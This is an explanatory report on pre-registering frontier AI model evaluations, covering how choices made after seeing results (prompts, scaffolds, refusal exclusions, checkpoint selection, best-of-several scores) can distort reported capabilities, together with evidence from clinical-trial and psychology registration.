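# Pre-registration and public registries for frontier AI model evaluations

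## What registering an evaluation in advance means

Pre-registration means writing down how a study will run and how its results will be judged, then filing the dated plan somewhere outside the researcher's control before any results exist. Medical researchers and psychologists have used it for years. More recently, academics and at least one government institute have applied it to evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or how it behaves. Its results can affect whether and how a company releases the model, so outsiders have reason to care whether the testers set the rules before or after they saw the scores.

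### Who tests frontier models, and what hangs on the results

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safety evaluations as measurements of safety-relevant capabilities or behaviours. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four forms. The cheapest is a set of questions that software grades automatically. In agent tests, the model uses tools to complete a task with many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests can finish within a few days, while the most thorough tests can take several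 weeks.

Developers test their own models, and third-party evaluators (non-profits, companies and government institutes) test them too. Third parties have no product to sell, and the AI Security Institute argues that this independence makes its checks on a company's claims more credible. Government institutes can also use national security information that private testers lack. Ten governments and blocs, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, now work together on testing methods through a network of such institutes. Developers also take part in outside testing. OpenAI writes in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that work with the US and UK institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems.

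Evaluation results affect release decisions through thresholds. Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names the capability levels at which the company will act. A typical threshold concerns a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the evaluation checks whether the model has any of the capabilities specified beforehand, and the finding informs later decisions. A model that reaches a threshold may get closer monitoring, limits on its use or a later release date. This process does not certify that a model is safe, and in 2024 the UK institute considered the science too young for an independent test to give confident assurance of safety.

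The public mostly learns of the results from a model report, also known as a system card or model card, which the developer typically publishes when it releases the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies and government institutes cite the results in these reports to support important claims about a model's level of risk. Readers get the method, scores and conclusion together, so they cannot tell in what order the testers arrived at them, and usually cannot tell what the testers left out. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers said very little about why the company chose the benchmarks it reported, or whether it had run others.

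### The basic terms

A protocol is the written plan of an evaluation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, defines it as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". These procedures cover which test items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its responses. Interpreting the results is outside the paper's scope. A protocol for registration must also state how the testers will interpret the results, because the same score, such as 60%, can support quite different conclusions.

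The Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research* describes pre-registration as making a plan before anyone examines the data and using a website to create a time-stamped record of it that nobody can alter afterwards. The literature often mentions two such websites, the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted. According to Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, their forms include fields for details such as hypotheses, sampling plans, rules for excluding data, outcome measures and the criteria for drawing a conclusion.

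In *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, the Center for Open Science, the non-profit behind OSF, distinguishes four points at which researchers can preregister a study: before the data exist, before anyone has observed them, before the researcher has observed them, or before the researcher has analysed them. An AI test can easily meet the first and strictest condition, because its data do not exist until someone runs the model. But running a model can take seconds and cost pennies, which makes it tempting to run the test first and register it afterwards. A time stamp shows only that the plan existed on a certain day, not that nobody had already tried the test, so Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, wants researchers to attest that data collection has not begun and to disclose their pilot runs.

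A registry is a catalogue, run by someone other than the tester, that stores plans with their dates and identifiers. It lets outsiders find out that a study was under way even if its results never appear, which a date stamp alone cannot do. On OSF, a researcher may embargo a plan for up to four years, after which it becomes public. If a researcher withdraws a plan, a public notice of the withdrawal remains. The Center for Open Science says this is because a registry exists partly to stop unwelcome studies from going unreported.

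Writers disagree on whether a plan must be public to count as pre-registered. Vaccaro defines the practice as a public commitment. Carro and colleagues allow private registration with selected parties, and McCaslin and colleagues accept either a public statement or a plan shared with a credible third party. The broader definition suits frontier safety testing better, since a detailed plan for testing a model's knowledge of weapons could itself help someone misuse the model. Its drawback is that the public may never learn that a confidential filing exists, although the filing can be used to settle a later dispute about dates.

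A second ambiguity is whether anyone has approved the plan. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't require approval. In a Registered Report, a journal sends the plan to reviewers before the results are known and promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the method. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" for both arrangements. A registered evaluation may therefore be badly designed, even if its registration date is reliable.

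An everyday example shows how the remaining terms fit together. A commuter wants to know whether cycling to work is faster than taking the bus. She writes down that she will time ten mornings of each, door to door, compare the two averages, and switch to cycling if it is at least five minutes faster. She emails this to a colleague before the first ride. The note is her protocol, and sending it is the pre-registration. Comparing the two averages is a confirmatory analysis, because she planned it in advance. On average, cycling is three minutes faster, so by her own rule she stays with the bus. She then notices that on dry mornings cycling was eight minutes faster. That is an exploratory analysis, because she thought of it only after seeing the numbers. The pattern may well be real, and she could test it next month, but she was bound to notice something in a few weeks of data. She also missed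 one bus morning because of a strike, so she averaged nine instead of ten. Any such departure from the plan is a deviation. If she mentions it, her colleague can judge whether it matters.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) makes the same division in a test of commercial language models. It concerns p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something gives the desired result. The researchers first piloted their procedure on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, the 11 configurations, the exclusion rules and the thresholds on AsPredicted, then waited until new models came out, six of which were eligible. They used only the first, Grok 4.20, as the confirmatory test and labelled the other five exploratory, although they ran all six under the same registered protocol. Exploratory work is just as legitimate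 as confirmatory work. The Center for Open Science describes it as a search in which the main worry is missing a discovery, whereas in a confirmatory test the main worry is a false positive.

### A registered plan can change

Evaluators can change a registered plan, though newcomers often assume they can't, as long as the original stays on record and readers can see what changed, when and why. The Center for Open Science calls registration "a plan, not a prison" and expects most registered studies to change.

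How researchers should change a registered plan depends on how much of the data they have seen. The Center for Open Science advises that they can file a new version before data collection. Once analysis has begun, they should still run and report the analysis they registered, and label anything new as exploratory. Exceptions include cases where the data violate the assumptions of the planned statistical test. Even then, researchers should state the old plan, explain why they left it and let readers see the outdated analysis.

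*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks the predictions, exact prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts before any real run. If the researchers later find a flaw, they leave the locked file unchanged, and it remains the reference for every experiment they ran under it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is looser, reporting 147 logged amendments to its registered plan. This still counts as registration because readers can inspect the log. With so many changes, though, the log matters more to readers than the original plan. The most important amendments to check are those that affected a hypothesis, which the researchers disclose wherever they rely on them.

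A plan can also include conditional steps and still be specific. Vaccaro gives the example of a rule that adds 500 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text) if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%. A tester who follows that rule has not deviated, because the plan already included it. This is useful in frontier testing, where evaluators trying to find the upper limit of a model's ability often have to adjust their prompts as they go.

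### Four practices that are easy to confuse

A registered protocol covers one planned test or set of tests and what the testers intend to do. Three other practices are described in similar words or involve some of the same documents.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of frontier models, with commercial and safety-relevant information about each model and its deployer, and that developers report to it before public deployment. A government could hold a complete entry for a model without knowing how anyone planned to test it. Conversely, an evaluation protocol can be filed before the models it covers are released, as in the p-hacking study.

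Publishing a safety framework comes closer to registration, because the company names its thresholds in advance. But a company can commit to act once a model gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon without specifying which tests count, how hard testers will try to draw out the model's abilities, or what score would show that the model has crossed the threshold. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described a long-term goal of having, for each threshold, a set of evaluations and a definition, made beforehand, of which results lie above it. Some companies already do part of this privately. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" before testing and suggests that sharing them more publicly would make its reports more transparent. A company that reaches its verdict by weighing many kinds of evidence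 together could still register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk.

The fourth practice is reporting methods after the fact, as in model reports and formats such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on designing and running outside tests, and OpenAI has since summarised what an assessment should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Such disclosure can show readers exactly what the testers did, but not when they decided to do it. Carro and colleagues warn that a factsheet completed afterwards may make questionable practices look legitimate and give a false sense of quality. Registration still depends on good reporting, because readers need an account of the finished test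 to compare with the plan. The two overlap in STREAM, a reporting standard that includes a question about whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance.

### How the idea reached AI evaluation

The first calls for pre-registration came from machine learning research and did not concern the safety of frontier models. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, held a workshop called *The pre-registration experiment* in 2020, and its successor, *The pre-registration workshop*, followed in 2021. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argued for pre-registration in research on language, and Hofman and colleagues published their template at the end of 2023. The UK institute's remarks in 2024 brought the term into government testing of frontier models. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* appeared in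 May 2025, STREAM in August, and PREP-Eval, a full protocol, later that year. Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents and the registered workflow in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* both appeared in 2026. The move from recommendations to full protocols addressed a complaint by Carro and colleagues that the UK institute, RAND and STREAM all favoured pre-registration but gave little detail on how to do it.

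## How choices made after seeing results distort an evaluation

An evaluator makes many small decisions about a test, and most of them have several defensible options. Decisions made before running the model raise the score by chance about as often as they lower it. Once the evaluator knows which option gives the more welcome score, the decisions tend to shift the result in that direction. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people look harder for mistakes in a disappointing result than in a pleasing one, and in a complicated test they will usually find something to fix.

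*ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates the argument that choosing a statistical test after seeing the data can invalidate its p-value, even if the evaluator runs no other test. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. The calculation assumes that the evaluator would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led to a different test, the evaluator had more than one chance of finding an effect, and the p-value accounts for only one.

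### A 100-question example

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a 100-question test of dangerous knowledge. The model's true rate is 55%, meaning that it would get 55% right over an endless supply of similar questions, so it should get the safeguards. But its score on any particular 100 questions will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the developer runs the test once and accepts the score, there is about a 13% chance that the model will get 49 or fewer right and be wrongly cleared.

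Now suppose the developer runs the test five times, each time on fresh questions, and reports the lowest score. All five scores are at or above the 50% line with a probability of 0.8653⁵, or about 0.485, so the lowest score falls below the line about 51% of the time. The average of all five runs would fall below it only about 1% of the time, so the distortion comes from selecting the lowest score, not from the extra testing. Reporting the highest score distorts the result in the other direction. A model with a true rate of 45% has a 51% chance that the best of its five scores will be above 50%.

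These figures assume that the runs are independent, with each set of questions a new random draw from the same pool. Repeating the same 100 questions breaks this assumption. A model that always gave the same answers would get the same score all five times, so choosing among the runs would make no difference.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found, across 60,000 attempts by three models at agent tests, that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers looked at. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. Published error margins may cover only this kind of variation. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* warns that its confidence intervals reflect repeated attempts at the same problems and can miss uncertainty from the choice of problems.

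### The choices open to an evaluator

Rerunning a test is only one way to get another score. Vaccaro lists about 30 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing the results of an experiment with AI agents. Most of the choices that matter in frontier testing fall into eight categories.

| Choice | What the evaluator can vary |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to test, and whether its safeguards are on |
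| Prompt | The wording, the worked examples and the order of the instructions |
| Tools | The scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent), the tools it offers and the computing resources |
| Attempts | The number of tries per question, the length of each try and the rule for repeating failures |
| Question set | The benchmark, any subset of it and the answer format |
| Grader | A person, a fixed rule or a second AI model, and the marking instructions |
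| Exclusions | Whether refusals, crashes and faulty questions count as failures or drop out |
| Summary statistic | The average, the best of several tries or the most common answer |

The effect of a choice varies widely from test to test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on one coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperature settings. These differences were not statistically significant, so they are not evidence that one prompt is better than another, but an evaluator who chose the settings after seeing the results could still report the 80%.

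Few readers would think to ask about some of these choices, such as the limits on computing resources. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks with the same scaffold and changed only those limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and part from the model using the extra memory to try solutions that would otherwise have been impossible.

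A reported score depends on both the number of attempts and the statistic used to summarize them. OpenAI gave o3 16 tries at each hacking challenge and reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 tries succeeds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that developers reported pass@12 for hacking, often a single try for AI self-improvement, and the consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions. Such differences can be justified, since a hacker can keep trying until something works, but the choice of statistic can change the result considerably. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found gaps of up to 24.9 points between the chance of succeeding at least once in several tries and the chance of succeeding every time.

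Excluding refused questions can reverse a ranking. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a molecular biology test, and it scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4 cannot reach 50% and GPT-5.5 ranks higher, but if refusals are excluded, Opus 4 ranks higher. Evaluators could reasonably count refusals to measure what an ordinary user would get from the model, or exclude them to measure what the model would reveal if its refusals failed.

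Removing broken tasks can also distort a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, were broken. Removing them is good practice, but an evaluator who inspects only the tasks the model failed will remove only failures, so the score will rise even if every removal is justified.

The choice of model version can matter most. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the one described to it as representative of the launch model, along with a version of that checkpoint trained without refusals. On one biosecurity task, the version without refusals set a record, while the representative checkpoint refused outright. SecureBio reported both results, and either one alone would have given a very different impression.

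A full description of the methods may still leave out choices that mattered. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues, in which independent teams submitted their own analyses and the organisers catalogued the teams' decisions. The decisions they could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### How the same question can get opposite answers

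Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how far these choices can change a conclusion. It tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen (the anchor). The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment.

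For each version, Vaccaro calculated an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when the estimate moves towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. The researcher could even have reported that three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring, which would look like confirmation of the finding even though the three had been selected for their results.

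The simulation, which Vaccaro calls illustrative, shows what a researcher could do but doesn't estimate how often researchers search in this way. Some of the spread is real, because responses to anchors may well differ between models and between questions for the same model. A researcher studying a single model would have had fewer versions to choose from, but still 270.

A much smaller change, to the format of the questions, altered a finding about a frontier model's knowledge of biology. SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. OpenAI gave it to o3 in a format with one correct choice per question. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* reports that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that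 required them to pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

The easier format probably could not separate o3 from o1 because their scores had reached its ceiling. It gave o3 a higher score than the other format did but hid o3's improvement over o1, so it is hard to tell in which direction it biased the results. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide a gain. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. The case is evidence that a conclusion can depend on the answer format, whatever the reason for choosing it.

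### Why a developer may want a low score

Researchers in most of science are under pressure to find an effect, but an AI developer can be under pressure in either direction. A high score on a general benchmark, such as a coding test, helps sell the model, while a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can spare the company work or delay. For example, OpenAI's safety framework calls for a Safeguards Report when a model reaches "High" capability. OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini had not reached that level in any category, so it did not need to produce a report, although it put safeguards in place anyway. Carro and colleagues warn that selective reporting could overstate both a model's performance and its safety.

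A developer can lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test more easily than it can raise a benchmark score. Raising a benchmark score takes a better prompt or scaffold, or repeated runs from which the developer keeps the best result. The developer can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. One run with a plain prompt and few tools may be enough, and it leaves no discarded results for anyone to discover.

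Weak elicitation matters because people who misuse a model may try harder than the testers did. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, advised testers to measure what a model could do after plausible further improvement. Thieves or employees might retrain a model, and users of a widely available one might find better prompts. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin. OpenAI's system card for o3 also describes its results as a lower bound. This caution is sensible, but readers cannot judge how much margin to leave unless they know how hard the testers tried.

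### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of selection among frontier models concerns general performance. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that scores models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there and could then publish the score of only one. It counted 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

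The statistical point is the same as in the 100-question example, except that the highest score replaces the lowest. Each variant's score is partly luck, so the best of several scores is on average higher than a single score, even if the variants are equally good. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

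How much a company gains from this is in dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but reported its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also notes that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

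The overlap confirms that the 17-point difference could be noise, but that does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the best of several scores is exploiting noise. The argument about new votes is stronger. The selection does not affect votes cast after it, so they gradually dilute the lucky earlier ones. Until enough new votes come in, even 11 points could move a model up a few places, given that 17 points spanned four models.

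Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants privately. If a company releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting the number of private variants and permanently publishing every score. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a company tested to get its winning score, which is also one purpose of a registry.

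### Whether independent reruns are enough

If developers routinely inflated their scores, outsiders who repeated the tests should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond, using one leading model from each of eight developers. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, but by less than three points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against gross inflation on a well-known public test. But it covers only one benchmark, and Epoch's margins of error were too wide to detect a small bias. Outsiders also couldn't tell from a rerun of GPQA whether a company had left a less flattering benchmark out of its report.

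Vaccaro makes a similar point about publishing code. Other researchers can use the code to rerun the final version of an experiment and may well get the same numbers, but they cannot see which prompts and models the original researchers tried first. They could test alternatives themselves, though few reviewers have the time or budget.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable result, so registration is more necessary. Horton's argument is stronger for a public model, on which anyone can rerun the experiment, than for an unreleased one, which outsiders may be able to access for only a few days or not at all.

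## What registration has achieved in medicine and psychology

Supporters of registered AI evaluations often point to other fields, where the evidence on registration is mixed. Much of it shows that a registered plan achieves little when it is vague, when nobody penalises those who ignore it, or when nobody compares it with the published report. Two accounts imply more consistent benefits. Carro and colleagues write that registration in medicine and psychology tends to reduce false positives, and Vaccaro writes that early evidence from the social sciences suggests the reforms are working.

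### How trial registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that opened in 2000 and is maintained by the National Library of Medicine. Its first purpose was to tell patients with serious diseases about trials of experimental drugs, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that registration was still largely voluntary and that registries held only a small proportion of trials. Doctors were therefore hearing about only some trials.

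The committee's 11 member journals agreed to consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time enrolment began. In its follow-up statement, ICMJE (2005) also required researchers to complete all 20 fields of a minimum data set from the World Health Organization.

In 2007, the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which requires those responsible for certain trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices to register them and post summary results. It exempts the earliest drug trials (phase 1) and small feasibility studies of devices. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to post results to trials of products that regulators had not approved, as *Changes from Current Practice Described in the Final Rule* (2016) explains. Before then, a company that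 abandoned a failed drug could keep the trial's results to itself.

| Rule | Register by | Post results by | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors | Start of patient enrolment | No deadline | Refusal to publish |
| US law, for the trials it covers | 21 days after the first patient enrols | One year after collection of the main data ends, with some extensions | Fines, loss of federal grants, court action |
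| US National Institutes of Health, for trials it funds | 21 days after the first patient enrols | One year after collection of the main data ends | Loss of current or future funding |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day from anyone who fails to correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice. The University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024) lists the current maximum as over $14,000.

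A trial entry under the 2017 rule lists the disease, the treatment, the study design, the planned number of participants and the criteria for admitting them. It also names and describes each primary outcome (the main measure of whether the treatment works) and secondary outcome, and states when each will be measured. But researchers don't have to submit the full protocol and statistical analysis plan until they submit the results. They could therefore commit to measuring blood pressure at 12 weeks without specifying how they will account for patients who drop out or which statistical test they will use.

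### Fewer positive results in heart trials

Large heart trials provide striking evidence that registration changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

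The later trials also suggest how registration might have caused the drop. In 12 of them, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to relabel one of those measures as the primary outcome, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported success, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded anyway. Either figure is close to the 57% that reported success in the earlier period.

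A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not support a causal conclusion. They found evidence against one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared treatments with existing drugs. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo comparison. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

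The trials' dates are another problem. Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so most of those 18 cannot have registered there before enrolling patients. Their investigators may still have declared the outcomes before knowing the results, but that is a weaker safeguard than registration before enrollment, which the journal editors later demanded.

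A better comparison is between registered and unregistered trials of the same treatment. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues made this comparison in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (2016), using 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials of one treatment. They measured effects with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The odds ratio was on average 19% lower in trials not registered in advance than in registered trials, so the treatment looked more beneficial. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so chance could explain the difference. Dechartres and colleagues decided against adding more trials to reach statistical significance, because they would have been making that choice in response to their results.

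Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because researchers who register differ from those who don't. Drug companies register more often than academics and also tend to report more favourable results, which could hide a benefit of registration. Small or poorly run trials may register late and exaggerate their effects for other reasons, which could make registration seem more effective than it is.

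Comparisons within a single field have had mixed results. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive outcomes in 67% of trials registered in advance and 73% of the rest. In acupuncture, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found the reverse pattern, with significant results in 58% of trials registered in advance and 51% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but they give little support to the idea that registration alone produced the whole fall that Kaplan and Irvin observed.

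### Late and missing results

One reason for a weak effect could be that many researchers ignored the rules. Of the 133 trials in Dechartres and colleagues' sample that began in or after July 2005, when the journal editors' policy applied, researchers had registered only 52% in advance and had never registered 17%. All 133 were still published, so evidently not every journal refused trials that broke the rules.

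The legal duty to post results has also had patchy success. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020, *The Lancet*) studied 4,209 trials whose results US law required sponsors to post. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and had posted results at all for 64%. Industry did better than universities. FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to fall under the law and were past their deadline. The two samples are defined differently, so the lower share of missing results is only weak evidence of progress.

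The FDA has used its powers sparingly. In July 2026, its list *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* contained eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026) reported two more notices that the agency sent in October. By contrast, in March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing results or stuck in quality review.

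Califf and colleagues defend this gradual approach, saying that a private warning followed by a formal notice works very well on those who receive them. The public list records a response letter for six of the eight notices, which gives the claim some support. But Califf ran the agency until January 2025, so he is partly judging his own work. The argument also covers only the trials that FDA pursues. Someone who misses the deadline has little reason to expect a notice and, so far, even less to expect a fine.

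Where no legal duty applies, reporting can be much worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the universities had not posted results on the registry for about 90% of the trials whose results were due by October 2020. By the researchers' count, US law covered only four of these trials. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. The finding still suggests that a weakly enforced law works better than an unenforced norm, although the institutions being compared differ as well as the rules.

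Registration is useful even when many researchers fail to report their results, though studies of effect sizes don't measure this benefit. Because researchers had to create an entry at the start, the FDA and outsiders can count the trials whose results never appeared. Without a registry, they could not name those trials or write to the people responsible.

### Outcomes that changed before publication

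A registered plan helps readers only if someone checks it against the published report. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose and explain the change. For each of the 67 trials, the team took the outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry if there was no such protocol, and looked for each one in the article.

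The team found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team did not count declared changes as discrepancies, but researchers had declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

Goldacre and colleagues then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Both said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers had included hundreds of unplanned ones. *The New England Journal* also argued that any interested reader could compare the documents. The COMPare team had needed one to seven hours per trial to do that, with a second researcher and a senior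 academic checking the work.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the more substantial objection that planned outcomes can turn out to be badly chosen, and argued that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to let researchers change outcomes, provided they disclose the changes. A fairer criticism of the 58-trial figure is that it counts missing minor outcomes as discrepancies along with missing primary ones, and that the team did not judge whether any discrepancy altered a trial's conclusion. Only 13 trials (19%) left at least one planned primary outcome unreported.

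Other research suggests that switching outcomes can favour the result the researchers wanted. In a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, cited by Goldacre and colleagues, the median share of trials with a discrepancy in a primary outcome was 31%. Eight of the studies examined how switching affected statistical significance, and it favoured significant results in half of the trials that could be assessed.

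Registering outcomes did not stop researchers from changing them, even in trials published in the most prestigious journals. But the COMPare team could detect the changes only because a dated plan existed. The team also published its data, which let others correct its work. It knows of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it recorded.

### Psychology and economics

Psychologists took up preregistration after finding that their published results often failed to replicate. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 replication project in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Registration in psychology is mostly voluntary and has no equivalent of the FDA's fines, though some journals award a badge to articles with a registered plan.

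The largest difference appears in Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, published in 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared all 71 psychology Registered Reports they could find with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

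Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Of the 71 Registered Reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, often because someone doubted the original finding. Among the 30 that tested new ideas, the success rate was 50%, still far below 96%. Researchers may also choose this format for their riskier hypotheses. The comparison also cannot show how much each part of a Registered Report contributed, whether the plan fixed in advance, the expert review of that plan, or the promise to publish whatever the result.

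One study suggests that ordinary preregistration is not enough by itself. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed, but they did not have a lower proportion of positive results or smaller effects. The matching was imperfect because researchers chose whether to register, but the findings are direct evidence against Vaccaro's more optimistic summary.

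Researchers often depart from their plans without telling readers, which may help explain the finding. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined 27 studies that *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its deviations and nine disclosed none. The undisclosed changes mostly concerned the number of participants, the reasons for excluding data and the statistical analysis, all of which can change whether a result is statistically significant. These were some of the first preregistered studies in the field, so later practice may be better.

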